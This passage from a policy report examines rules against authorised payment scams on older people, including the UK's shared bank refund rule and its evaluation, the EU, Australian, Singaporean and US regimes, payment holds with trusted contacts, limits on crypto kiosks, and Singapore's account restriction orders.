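Making one bank pay for everything can cause the opposite mistake. In the example, 960 of the 1,000 payments are honest. If the check inconveniences each of those customers by the equivalent of £5, it costs them £4,800. Adding the bank's £6,000 brings the total to £10,800, which is more than the £10,000 saved. The bank might run the check anyway, because its customers bear the £4,800.

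### The British rule

Many large British banks refunded some victims under a voluntary code that began in 2019. In 2023, members of the code refunded 68% of what their customers lost to authorised payment fraud, while most other firms refunded about 17% on average. These figures come from Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned. Under the code, the victim's bank generally paid the refund, and the bank that held the scammer's account paid nothing.

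The 2024 rule splits each refund equally between the victim's bank and the bank that received the money. The victim reports the scam to her bank, which must notify the receiving bank within two hours and normally refund her within five business days. It can pause that deadline to gather information, but it must close the claim within 35 business days. It may deduct an excess of up to £100. The banks don't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. The regulator lowered this cap from the originally proposed £415,000 shortly before the rule began.

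A bank can refuse a refund if the customer, through gross negligence, ignored a clear warning, reported the scam late, withheld information the bank reasonably asked for, or refused to involve the police. It cannot use this exception, or deduct the excess, if the customer's vulnerability materially affected her ability to protect herself.

Vulnerability depends on a person's circumstances, not on age alone. An 82-year-old with dementia would very probably qualify as vulnerable, while a healthy one who ignored a clear warning might not. Payment providers apply the test very differently. Frontier Economics found that, on average, 17% of claims came from customers classed as vulnerable, but the share ranged from 2% at one firm to 38% at another. Some of that range may reflect differences in the firms' customers.

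The rule covers only transfers between UK accounts at different firms, made over the country's two main systems for instant and same-day payments. It excludes cash, cards, payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and disputes with genuine businesses over poor goods or services. It also excludes transfers between a customer's own accounts, unless a scammer controlled the receiving account.

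These exclusions would have limited refunds in the American cases described earlier. Sharon Brightwell handed cash to a courier, so a British bank would have owed her no refund. The cap would have covered less than a fifth of Steve Beauchamp's $690,000 loss, and he would have got nothing back for any money he sent to a cryptocurrency exchange.

In the first year, only 108 eligible British claims exceeded the £85,000 cap, and less than 5% of eligible losses were above it. A similar cap would probably leave much more uncovered in the United States, where losses above $100,000 make up most of the total that older people report to the FTC.

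Victims of investment scams may also miss the deadline for claiming, which is 13 months after the last fraudulent payment. Refundee, a company that represents victims, found that its clients took an average of 18 months to report an investment scam, based on 594 cases. Other victims may report sooner.

### Losses in the first year

To find out whether the rule reduced fraud, Frontier Economics collected data from payment providers that handle 95% of the UK's instant bank transfers. It compared scams from the rule's first year with those from April to December 2023, before firms began preparing for it. Recent scams have had less time to come to light, so the comparison of losses included only scams that victims reported within six months.

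Losses were 21% lower after the rule began, a fall of about £73 million a year. Scams fell from about 23,300 a month to 20,400. UK Finance reported that claims rose in 2025, but it counts claims when banks close them, so its figures include many scams from before the rule.

The refund rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. Around the same time, more firms began checking that the name a customer typed matched the name on the receiving account, and banks gained the power to delay suspicious payments for longer. Comparing one year with another cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of refunds.

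Differences between firms give somewhat better evidence. Before the rule, some firms received far more fraudulent money than others relative to their size, so they had the most to lose from sharing the cost of refunds. The five firms with the highest rates cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut them by at most 23%, and some not at all. We would expect this pattern if shared liability led firms to reduce fraud. But firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next anyway, and those with weak controls could improve most easily.

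Interviews with the firms also suggest that the rule had some effect. At one firm that had never joined the voluntary code, the prospect of paying refunds led the chief executive to order a review of its fraud controls. The firm called the rule "the main driver behind the investment", and its losses were about half what it had forecast. The rule probably caused some of the £73 million fall, but how much is unknown. When the Payment Systems Regulator announced the results, however, it attributed the fall of nearly 35,000 scams a year to the policy without qualification.

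The true effect could also be larger than £73 million. Frontier Economics argues that fraud would otherwise have grown, partly because AI gives criminals better tools. This is plausible, but the evaluation did not measure what AI contributed.

The rule cost payment providers an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud. Their total spending on refunds hardly changed, because they refunded a larger share of smaller total losses. Subtracting the extra costs from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

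That result depends on two uncertain assumptions. If scams that take longer to report fell by the same proportion as other scams, the benefit would rise by £18 million. If the rule caused all the recent growth in scams that send money abroad, the benefit would fall by £39 million. With both adjustments, the result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

Investment scams are the largest gap in this evidence. The evaluation used data from December 2025, when many victims of investment scams from the previous year had probably not yet discovered the fraud. The 21% fall is therefore weak evidence about the type of scam that costs older people most. Neither the evaluation's summary report nor the regulator's published data gives results by age.

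### Why the refund rate is 65%, 88% or 97%

British sources quote three very different refund rates for the same policy:

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 65% | Refunds as a share of all confirmed losses, including many that the rule excludes |
| 88% | Refunds as a share of losses in claims that firms accepted as eligible |
| 97% | Refunds for "in-scope" claims, which the regulator's announcement does not define further |

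Suppose customers lose £100 to scams, and their banks accept £74 of this as eligible and refund £65. The banks have then refunded 65% of all losses but 88% of eligible losses.

The 88% comes from the Payment Systems Regulator, which reports that victims received £316 million in the rule's first 18 months. Customers made about 438,300 claims in that time, and firms accepted about 301,500 as eligible. The 88% excludes the other claims, so a person whose bank rejects her claim because she paid through a cryptocurrency exchange gets nothing but does not lower the rate.

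The 97% figure probably leaves out the £100 excess and losses above the cap, which banks do not have to refund. The average refund in the first year was only about £1,060, so the excess alone could explain much of the difference between 88% and 97%.

Of the three figures, 65% is the best guide to how much of the money lost to scams comes back. It is also the only one that Frontier Economics could compare with the period before the rule, when the rate was 54%. But it leaves out people who never claim, and in a January 2025 survey, only about half of victims had tried to get their money back.

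Around this average, individual firms' refund rates ranged from 21% to 94%. Former members of the voluntary code refunded 73% of losses overall, compared with 35% at other firms. Some of this gap is due to differences in how firms record claims and how many of their customers pay cryptocurrency exchanges. But one consumer group described two cases with the same facts in which one bank paid within five days and the other refused.

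### Carelessness and false claims

Banks warned that customers would take less care if someone else covered their losses. One bank told Frontier Economics that a person buying expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace no longer had any incentive to check the seller. Consumer groups replied that there was "no evidence whatsoever" of widespread carelessness.

The evaluation did not find any either, although its tests were weak. Firms rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, but nobody recorded this figure before the rule, and gross negligence is a hard standard to meet. One bank said it had never rejected a claim on this ground for that reason, while another firm rejected 28% of claims by value.

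Repeat claims are a better test of whether refunds make customers careless, because a careless customer is more likely to fall for a second scam. Repeat claims were already a growing share of all claims before the rule, and their share did not grow faster afterwards. However, only 24% of people in the January 2025 survey knew about the rule, so it is unlikely to have made most people less careful. People could still become less careful as more of them learn that they may get a refund.

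The concern that refunds make customers careless seems weakest for the scams that cost older people most. A widower who sends his savings to a woman he expects to marry does not think he is taking a risk, so the prospect of a refund is unlikely to make him less careful. Several payment providers also thought that any carelessness would appear mainly in small purchases.

Some customers may invent scams to get refunds. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value for this reason, but false claims are difficult to prove within a few days. Cases that firms suspected but could not necessarily prove rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter. The larger firms that had not joined the voluntary code accounted for the whole increase.

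### Where the fraud moved

Stricter checks on one kind of payment can push criminals towards another, an effect known as displacement. After several stable years, losses from authorised payments to foreign accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused the whole increase, that increase would cancel out just over half of the £73 million reduction. Frontier Economics could not establish how much of the increase the rule caused, though most of its interviewees believed that criminals were changing their methods.

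Losses from payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million. This is weaker evidence of displacement, because the growth began before the regulator settled the rule, and these losses fell slightly after the rule took effect. Much of the growth is already in the data behind the £73 million, so subtracting it would count it twice. Losses from unauthorised payments hardly changed.

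Even without displacement, the exclusion of cryptocurrency exchanges matters for older people, because scammers who offer fake investments often ask for cryptocurrency.

### The banks' objections

Banks object most strongly to paying for scams that begin on other companies' services. According to regulator figures cited by Frontier Economics, 69% of authorised payment frauds start on online platforms, and these account for 30% of the money lost. Calls and texts account for 12% of the cases but 31% of the money. Platforms and phone companies contribute nothing to refunds under the British rule.

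This is a good argument for making those companies pay as well, but a weaker one for ending refunds by banks. A bank can sometimes recognise a suspicious payment wherever the scam began. It can also refund the victim first and recover part of the money from a platform later, so that an older person doesn't have to argue with three companies at once.

Banks also argue that they cannot stop many of these payments, because the customer logs in from her usual phone, passes every security check and insists the payment is genuine. Staff sometimes spend hours trying to persuade one person that she is being deceived, and some victims still refuse to believe it. One payment provider described prevention as "almost non-existent" for small, one-off purchases.

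Some scams, such as bank impersonation, are easier to stop. One bank added a notice in its app, much like Monzo's, that shows whether its staff are really calling. It also added software rules to detect payments to bank impostors, and reported that these scams fell by more than 70%. This is the bank's own figure and has no comparison group, but it suggests that banks had not yet tried every useful measure.

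Smaller firms worry about the cost of refunds. At most firms in the evaluation, annual refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but at one they rose by 2.6%. A firm like that may have less to spend on new products, and the risk could discourage others from entering the market. The evaluation found no clear evidence that firms had left because of the rule. Supporters can also argue that a firm with many refunds often has many victims, who previously bore those losses themselves. That argument is weaker for a small firm that has good controls but receives one very large claim.

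### The same scams under other rules

Other governments have given banks narrower duties or divided the responsibility among more companies. The table compares what happens when an older person makes a bank transfer herself after two common kinds of deception:

| Rules | A caller poses as her bank | A fake firm sells her an investment |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Refund of up to £85,000 | The same, unless she pays a foreign account or a cryptocurrency exchange |
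| European Union (not yet law) | Full refund | Usually none, unless her bank had good reason to suspect fraud |
| Australia (from March 2027) | Compensation if a company failed in its duties | The same |
| Singapore | None under the shared responsibility rules | None under the shared responsibility rules |
| United States | Usually none under federal law | Usually none under federal law |

### The European Union

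The EU already protects victims of unauthorised payments fairly well. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026) summarises the case of a Polish woman who was selling something online when she followed a fraudulent link and entered her bank login details on a fake website. A thief then transferred about €700 from her account. In October 2026 the court ruled that her bank had to refund her immediately, even if it considered her grossly negligent. The bank could try to recover the money from her later, but would have to prove the negligence.

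If the scammer had persuaded her to make the transfer herself, that ruling would not have helped her. The proposed Payment Services Regulation would change this for one kind of scam, in which the scammer pretends to be from the customer's own bank. The bank would have to refund the whole payment, provided she tells it promptly and reports the fraud to the police. It would have 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). It could refuse only if it had good reason to suspect that she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, and it would have to prove this.

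The rule does not cover scammers who pose as relatives, police officers or investment advisers. A customer could therefore get a full refund under the rule if she obeyed a scammer who used a cloned voice to pose as her bank's fraud team, but not if the scammer had cloned her daughter's voice. She would be just as badly deceived in either case, but supporters of this narrow approach can argue that a bank has more control over how criminals imitate it than over how they imitate a customer's family.

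Another part of the regulation may help some of the people this rule leaves out. The agreed text (Council of the EU, 2026) requires a bank to suspend a payment if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud. If the bank lets the payment through anyway, the customer does not bear the loss unless she acted fraudulently, and the bank must prove that it followed the rule. An unusual payment is not enough by itself to justify suspicion. How much this helps victims of romance and investment scams will depend on what courts accept as objective reasons to suspect fraud.

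Under the regulation, online platforms that learn of fraudulent content and fail to remove it would also have to compensate banks that have refunded the victims, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. This would give platforms a reason to act on warnings, though not to find scams before anyone reports them. The rule may cover few investment scams, because a platform owes nothing unless a bank has paid a refund, and banks will usually not have to refund victims of fake investment advertisements.

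For such advertisements, it may matter more that very large platforms and search engines would have to ask advertisers of financial services to show that they have permission to sell those services, much as Ofcom's draft code proposes in Britain.

None of this is law yet. National governments approved the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The European Parliament's economic committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so the new refunds are unlikely to begin before late 2028.

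### Australia and Singapore

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework will require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams. Parliament passed it in February 2025, and the main duties start on 31 March 2027. The largest fines exceed A$50 million.

Victims can claim compensation if a company failed in its duties, but they will not get automatic refunds. Several companies can share the cost. Suppose a retired man loses A$100,000 after seeing a deepfake investment advertisement. If the platform ignored earlier reports about the advertiser and his bank missed obvious warning signs, each might have to pay part of the loss. If both had taken reasonable steps, he would bear the whole loss.

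The Australian approach fits the least-cost argument better than the British rule in one respect, because it gives every company that could have stopped a scam a reason to try. It is harder on victims, who cannot easily find out what a bank or platform knew, and this is partly why Australian consumer groups wanted British-style refunds. The duties have not yet begun, so there is no evidence on whether the threat of compensation and fines works as well as a duty to refund.

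Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which began in December 2024, sets more precise duties. For example, a bank must block high-risk transactions for 12 hours after someone activates a new digital security token, the software that approves payments. This gives the real customer time to notice if a thief activated it. Phone companies must block texts that come from unauthorised senders or contain known scam links.

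When a scam occurs, investigators first check whether the bank fulfilled all its listed duties. If it didn't, the bank pays the whole loss. If the bank did but the phone company failed in its own duties, the phone company pays. If both complied, the victim bears the loss. Each company can therefore know in advance what it has to do, and its records should usually show whether it complied.

The framework applies only when a scammer steals someone's login details through a fake website or message and then uses them to make a payment. Its duties would cover an attack like the one on OCBC's customers in December 2021. It does not cover payments that victims make themselves, so most victims of romance and investment scams get no help from it. Because the scope is narrow, customers still have a strong reason to be careful, but fluent chatbots and convincing deepfakes do the most damage in the cases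 it excludes.

### The United States

In the United States, the main federal protection is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. It limits what customers lose to unauthorised electronic payments, generally to $50 if they report a stolen card or login within two business days of discovering the theft, and to $500 if they report it later. Customers can lose more if they don't report an unauthorised payment within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it.

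The Act usually protects a customer who is tricked into revealing a password, but not one who is tricked into sending the money.

Wire transfers, which can carry very large sums, generally fall outside the Act. State laws based on the Uniform Commercial Code apply instead, and under these a bank may not have to refund even an unauthorised wire if it followed a reasonable security procedure that the customer had agreed to. In January 2025, a federal judge ruled in the New York attorney general's case against Citibank that the Act could cover part of a wire that a customer orders online. Citibank appealed the ruling.

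Some protection is voluntary. Since 2023 Zelle, a payment network owned by large American banks, has required its members to refund victims of certain impostor scams. This policy does not help people who send a wire transfer or withdraw cash.

In August 2024 Democrats in Congress introduced the Protecting Consumers From Payment Scams Act, which would have extended the 1978 law to wire transfers and to payments that a scammer tricks the customer into making. The sending and receiving banks would have shared the cost of refunds, as in Britain. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

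American banks make much the same objections as British ones, and can also argue that their customers' losses are larger. If the bill had applied to Abigail Ruvalcaba, who sent more than $81,000 to a man posing as a soap opera actor, her bank might have had to refund whatever she sent electronically. It would not have had to refund what she lost by selling her home for far less than it was worth, because that loss was not a payment.

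## Payment holds, trusted contacts and limits

A payment hold is a delay that a bank or broker places on a transaction it suspects is fraudulent or exploitative. Unlike a refund, which is not always available, a hold can prevent the loss. It can work whether a cloned voice, a deepfake advertisement or months of affectionate texts deceived the victim, because all of these lead to a request for money. Scammers try to get the money quickly, and a hold can also give the victim time to doubt them or talk to someone else.

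Linda Kay Simmons, a 71-year-old author in Virginia, put nearly $16,000 in cash into a cryptocurrency kiosk because two men posing as sheriff's deputies had threatened her with arrest and demanded that she stay on the phone. Worried about her 6-year-old granddaughter, who was with her, Simmons borrowed a stranger's phone and called her daughter, who came and persuaded her to stop. "I didn't want to listen to her at first," Simmons recalls in AARP's *States Take Aim at Crypto ATM Fraud*. A hold is meant to allow time for such a conversation before any money is sent. Even when a courier collects cash at the door, as in Sharon Brightwell's case, the victim may first have withdrawn it from a bank, where a teller could ask why.

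### From alert to release

Suppose a 78-year-old woman asks her broker to sell $60,000 of shares and send the proceeds to a company she has never paid before. Software or an employee flags the payment as unusual for her.

An employee then asks what the payment is for, how she found the company and whether anyone told her to keep the payment secret. Scammers often coach victims on what to say, so the employee may learn more from questions that a script is unlikely to cover than from "Are you sure?" One such question might be whether she has ever managed to withdraw money from the investment.

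If the answers are worrying, the firm can call her trusted contact, a person she has named for this purpose. Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022), in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, explain that strict privacy laws used to impede such calls. In states with newer laws, staff are allowed to tell the contact that she could be the target of a scam and suggest that the contact talk to her. The contact gets no control over her money, unlike someone with power of attorney.

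The firm can also hold the payment. Under the model law that many states have followed, the firm keeps the money in escrow, starts an internal review and reports the results to the state securities regulator and adult protective services, which investigates abuse of older and disabled adults. A hold can typically last 15 days, and either agency can allow another 10.

If the review finds no sign of exploitation, the financial firm releases the payment. North Carolina's new law requires banks to end a hold early in that case, or when a court orders it, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen. If the financial firm still suspects a scam, it can refuse to pay while the hold lasts. Once the hold expires, a customer who still believes the scammer can generally insist on getting her money, unless a court intervenes.

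Most cases may never require a hold. The head of Alabama's securities division told Carlin and colleagues that firms resolve nine out of ten cases by calling the trusted contact and use a hold only as a last resort.

### What American law allows

American rules on holds come from several sources, and nearly all of them permit firms to act without requiring it:

| Rule | Firms covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|
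| Senior Safe Act (2018) | Financial institutions nationwide | Protects them from liability for reporting suspected exploitation, but gives no power to hold a payment |
| FINRA Rule 4512 | Brokers nationwide | Requires reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact |
| FINRA Rule 2165 | Brokers nationwide | Permits a hold on a payment or, since 2022, on a securities trade |
| State laws based on the Model Act (2016 onwards) | Mainly brokers and investment advisers | Permit a call to the trusted contact and a hold |
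| State hold laws for banks | Banks and other deposit-takers in about half the states | Permit a hold |

FINRA, a private body under federal supervision, regulates American brokers. State securities regulators wrote the Model Act, and 30 states had similar provisions by the end of 2020. *All in This Together* describes the 2022 change to Rule 2165, which extended temporary holds from payments to trades. This matters because a scammer may want an investor to sell shares before sending the money.

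A firm that notices a suspicious payment and does nothing generally breaks none of these rules. Rininger (2023) argues that permission still helps, because some institutions will adopt a policy only if the law expressly allows it. Before these laws, brokers already had to report suspicious payments to the US Treasury, but the money was often gone before anyone could investigate.

In July 2026, PBS News' *Older Americans face financial fraud* (2026) covered a new bill in Congress on scams against older people that concerns mutual funds. It would fill a gap, since FINRA's rules apply to brokers and many people buy shares directly from a fund company. LeadingAge (2026), an association of nonprofit aged-care providers, reports that proposals at a Senate hearing the same month included having banks intervene in large withdrawals and transfers.

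### Whether hold laws reduce abuse

States adopted these laws at different times, so Carlin and colleagues could compare how reports of abuse changed in states with a new law and in states without one. This comparison matters because reports were rising across the country. If monthly reports rose from 10 to 16 in a state without a law and from 10 to 14 in a state with one, the law's estimated effect would be two fewer reports a month.

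The researchers used suspicious activity reports, which financial firms must file with the Treasury, from 3,139 counties between 2014 and 2020. A county averaged 1.3 reports of elder financial exploitation a month. The laws reduced that by 0.186 reports, or about 14%. The effect grew from 9% after one year to 23% after two. This growth is plausible because firms had to train staff and collect the names of trusted contacts.

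Reports could fall even if abuse does not, because a call to a daughter might clear up a false suspicion and leave the firm with nothing to report. The researchers therefore also compared police-recorded crimes against people over 65 with those against people aged 50 to 64 in the same state and month. Financial crimes against the older group fell by 3.9% after one year and 7.2% after two. The fall was larger for crimes that cost the victim more than about $700.

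Other results also suggest that the laws caused the fall. It was larger where there were more investment advisers and where older people were more socially isolated, and the laws had no effect in counties without advisers or brokers. States that adopted a law early did not differ noticeably from the others in their earlier rates of abuse, incomes or share of older residents.

The size of the effect is less certain. *Deputization* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020), an early draft of the same study, found a fall of only 4% to 6%, though it covered a shorter period. Most of the later estimate comes from comparing states that adopted a law with states that never did. Comparisons between early and late adopters show almost no effect, perhaps because the effects of the early laws were still growing, which made those states poor controls.

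The best evidence for holds is largely about abuse by people the victim knows, which is its greatest weakness for AI-enabled fraud. Reports fell from banks and securities firms, which mostly report theft by relatives and caregivers, but not from money services businesses, such as money-transfer companies, which mostly report overseas scams. This does not prove that holds fail against foreign scammers, because the laws gave money services businesses no new powers. The data also end in 2020, before convincing voice clones were cheap, and do not record how often firms placed a hold or what happened next.

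### Training bank staff

A payment hold depends on someone recognising possible exploitation. AARP developed BankSafe, an online course that teaches bank and credit union staff to spot exploitation and intervene before the money leaves. In 2018, AARP and Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology tested the course at nearly 500 branches of 82 institutions in 11 states. The researchers followed 1,816 employees, some of whom had taken the course, for six months.

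AARP reports that each employee with BankSafe training saved customers an average of $865, compared with $70 for each untrained employee. Its *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019) describes this as 12 times more money saved. Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report* adds that trained employees reported exploitation at four times the rate of the control group.

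One case accounts for much of the difference in savings. According to Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works*, one customer in the trained group avoided losing $500,000, while the entire untrained group saved $54,384. Judging from the reported averages, the trained group had about 1,040 people and saved about $900,000. Without the $500,000 case, its average falls to about $385, a little over five times the untrained group's. That would still be a large effect, but a few big cases could easily change it.

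AARP created the course and helped write the evaluation. The training may also have made employees more likely to record the payments they stopped, as well as better at stopping them. AARP has since published larger savings totals, but it notes that these are estimates based on self-reported data and the 2019 study. They are not new evidence that the training works.

The test did not separate scams by strangers from theft by relatives. It also measured what happened in branches, and tellers do not see transfers that customers make on their phones.

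### How banks use AI to flag payments

For online payments, banks rely on software to flag possible fraud. They train a model on past payments, including ones customers later reported as fraud, and it learns which details tend to occur together in scams. A large transfer to a new payee an hour after the customer raised her payment limit will get a higher risk score than her monthly rent.

The right response to a payment depends on its amount as well as its fraud score. Suppose the software estimates a 5% chance that a $40,000 transfer is fraudulent, and a hold would stop half of such frauds. Holding the transfer would then prevent an average loss of $1,000. For a $200 payment with the same score, the figure is $5. A bank can therefore reasonably hold large payments even when 19 out of 20 are honest, although this delays the honest customers.

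Romance scams are harder for this kind of software to detect. After several payments, the scammer is a familiar payee, and the payments may look like support for a relative. Data from other banks can help, because the bank that holds the scammer's account may see several people sending money to it. Singapore's central bank is working with police and banks to test AI models trained on data from several banks and public agencies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). In a related trial, police gave banks details of scam-linked accounts, and for each account the banks found at least one other that nobody had reported.

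Since October 2025, Singapore's major banks have also blocked or held transactions that would drain large sums from accounts with significant balances. This rule does not need AI, and it targets the losses that harm older people most.

An alert can also become evidence against the bank. If a bank's software flags a transfer and an employee releases it anyway, the victim's lawyers can ask for the alert and the employee's notes. Gilfix and Gicqueau, in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk*, argue that such records may influence lawsuits over what a bank knew before it paid. The records matter most under laws that make a bank liable for fraud it should have noticed. American Banker's *States are holding banks more accountable for elder fraud* describes a proposed California bill, SB 278, that would let victims hold institutions accountable when the institutions reasonably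 should have known of the fraud.

The risk of such lawsuits gives banks a reason to take alerts seriously, but also to generate fewer of them. A bank that sets its software to flag only the most obvious cases will have fewer ignored alerts to explain in court. A law could reduce this problem by judging banks on whether their detection was reasonable as well as on how they handled each alert. Immunity for good-faith holds would also help, because a bank would then risk less by stopping a payment than by letting it through.

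### Limits on cryptocurrency kiosks

A cryptocurrency kiosk looks like a cash machine but turns banknotes into digital currency and sends it to an address the customer enters. Scammers like kiosks because there is no teller to ask questions and the money usually moves quickly to overseas exchanges that do not have to cooperate with American police.

The FBI received more than 13,460 complaints about kiosk scams in 2025, with losses of over $389 million. Losses rose 58% in a year, according to Money. In the FBI's 2024 figures, older people accounted for 86% of losses where the victim's age was known. If their share was the same in 2025, they lost about $335 million through kiosks, or roughly 4% of the $7.7 billion they reported losing in total.

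States have responded to scams at bitcoin ATMs with limits, warnings, refunds and bans. Axios' *States crack down on bitcoin ATMs as scams surge* (2025) reports that Vermont limited daily use and Arizona required refunds for transactions induced by fraud. A PYMNTS article describes one set of rules that caps transactions at $1,000 a day, and a New Hampshire bill that would impose a 48-hour cooling-off period on first-time customers. That delay is close to a payment hold, since most scam victims have presumably never used a kiosk before.

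A $1,000 cap would have protected most of the money Simmons put into the machine, unless the callers had sent her to other operators' kiosks. A cap does less against a scam that lasts for months. Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, limits cash deposits and withdrawals at kiosks to A$5,000. AUSTRAC also found that a woman in her 70s had put more than A$430,000 into kiosks after romance and investment scams, though it gives no dates for her payments. Under the A$5,000 limit, she could still have lost that much in about 86 deposits.

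In March 2026 Indiana became the first state to ban crypto ATMs, and Tennessee and Minnesota followed. Minnesota's ban began on 1 August, and operators must remove existing machines by the end of the year, according to Cirrone (*Minnesota's ban on crypto ATMs goes into effect after citizens report losing*, 2026). Watford reported in November that the victims increasingly included teenage boys as well as older people (*States, cities move to ban cryptocurrency kiosks as scams mount*, 2026).

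*Crypto kiosk chaos* (Slawsky, 2026) reports that kiosk operators prefer targeted rules and better fraud controls to bans. Iowa's attorney general, who is suing two operators, found that at least 95% of transactions at their machines in the state were fraudulent. Her counterpart in Washington, DC, put the share at 93% for another operator. These figures come from one side in lawsuits, but if they are even roughly right, a ban would inconvenience few honest customers, which weakens the operators' case.

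There is little evidence on how well the limits work. A California official told AARP that the state's daily limit appears to have reduced the loss per case, although complaints are still rising. Connecticut has no statewide figures, but a detective there who helped draft its law said police were taking far fewer cases. The 58% national increase does not prove that the limits failed, since many states adopted them only in 2025 or 2026. Nobody has yet compared states with and without limits the way Carlin and colleagues did for holds.

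Scammers may also switch to other ways of collecting money. Singapore's police report that victims increasingly hand over cash, gold and luxury watches in person. In the United States, a victim who cannot find a kiosk can still mail cash.

### Victims who will not believe it

Some victims keep paying after their family, bank and the police have all told them they are being scammed. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* describes a 64-year-old woman who gave S$400,000 to a man she believed loved her. A short hold does little to protect someone like her, because she will send the money when it ends.

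Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, lets police restrict such a person's bank accounts. Under the text reproduced in LawPlayer's *Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2025), an officer must have reason to believe that the person will send money to a scammer, or withdraw or borrow money on the scammer's behalf. The order must also be necessary to protect the person, taking into account how long relatives and others need to help. Police consider whether the victim has already paid and is still in touch with the scammer, according to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025).

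The order stops all transfers, withdrawals and new credit at the banks it names. It lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it five times, for a maximum of about six months. During that time, the victim must ask the police for permission to use her money.

According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026), police had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026. They had lifted one because the person no longer seemed likely to pay the scammer, two had run for the maximum period, and nine were still in force. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and police had agreed each time. By the end of June, the total had reached 18.

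Singapore recorded 16,821 scams in the first half of 2026, so police do seem to treat the orders as a last resort. But 18 orders are too few to explain the 17.9% fall in scam losses from a year earlier, and the government has not said how much money they saved or whether the two people whose orders expired started paying again. In the same period, the average loss among victims aged 65 and over rose by about a fifth, to S$42,347.

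### Who should decide

Supporters of holds argue that stopping a scam payment respects what the victim really wants. The woman in Singapore, for example, wanted to help a man who loved her, but no such man existed. Critics reply that adults are entitled to make foolish decisions, and that outsiders cannot always tell a scam from an unwise choice. A widow who lends money to a new partner her children dislike may look much like a scam victim. The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024) described Singapore's proposals as "intrusive measures", but also presented them as a response to scams that were getting worse every year.

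A further objection is that these rules treat customers differently by age. FINRA's hold rule covers everyone aged 65 and over, as well as younger adults with impairments that leave them unable to protect themselves. Maine set the age at 62, according to InvestmentNews' *Maine bill allows firms to delay transactions to protect older clients* (2025). Both require the firm to have reasonable grounds to suspect exploitation, but a firm can still delay a 65-year-old's payment in circumstances where it could not delay a 55-year-old's.

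The reason for an age threshold is that cognitive decline becomes more common with age and retirement savings are hard to replace. Carlin and colleagues cite an estimate that 15% to 20% of people aged 65 and over have mild cognitive impairment. Most people that age do not have it, which is a good reason to require specific evidence about the payment. Singapore's law has no age threshold, which avoids treating older people as less competent and protects a 40-year-old who is just as badly deceived, but exposes everyone to the restriction.

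A mistaken hold can harm customers, who might lose a house because the deposit arrived late or sell shares a week later at a lower price. Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a summary of the published version of the Carlin study, reports that customer complaints against advisers did not rise after states adopted hold laws. That is reassuring, though some customers will resent a delay without complaining.

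Procedures can limit the harm from holds. Florida's 2024 legislation requires banks to train their staff before placing holds (Florida Legislature, 2024) and lets a court shorten or extend the delay. Singapore offers less protection. A victim can appeal against an order only to the Commissioner of Police, who may decide without a hearing and whose decision is final. The order stays in force during the appeal. Letting the victim spend, say, S$2,000 a month without asking permission would be less intrusive, but the government has decided not to prioritise this because banks said it would require significant changes to their systems.

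A trusted contact can also be the person exploiting the customer. Carlin and colleagues cite a sample of 1,051 reports of elder financial exploitation, 36% of which involved a family member. Average losses were $50,200 when the victim knew the perpetrator and $17,000 when the perpetrator was a stranger. If a son is stealing from his mother, a call from her broker could alert him that the firm is suspicious. American hold laws address this by letting the firm decide whether to call, so staff can skip a contact they suspect. Naming two contacts who are not close to each other would also help.

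Letting customers choose their own restrictions in advance avoids much of this dispute. Singapore's banks offer Money Lock, which blocks online transfers from savings that customers choose to lock. By June 2026, about 589,000 customers had locked nearly S$49 billion, an average of roughly S$83,000 each. The country's compulsory retirement savings scheme, the Central Provident Fund, lets members lock withdrawals and name up to two people to receive copies of notices about important transactions.

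People make these choices when they are calm, and nobody has to judge whether they are competent. But those most at risk may never sign up, perhaps because they are sure they would recognise a scam. Banks could reduce this problem by offering the lock to every customer who opens a savings account or retires. Customers must also be able to unlock their money, and a scammer who can persuade a customer to empty an account can probably persuade them to remove the lock first. If removing the lock took several days, the customer's family or bank would have a chance to find out about the scam.

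## Teaching and warning older people

Delaying a payment helps only if somebody uses the time to question the fraudster's story. Education is meant to get older people to question it themselves, preferably before they contact the bank.

Lessons are cheap. Older people who complained to the FBI in 2025 lost an average of about $38,500, so a lesson costing $5 a person would pay for itself if it prevented one such loss among 7,700 people. Lessons also leave people free to spend their money as they like, whereas a hold on a payment overrides their choice. And lessons can protect people where no company has a duty to act. For example, when a courier comes to collect cash, as happened to Sharon Brightwell, the older person may be the only one left who can stop the payment.

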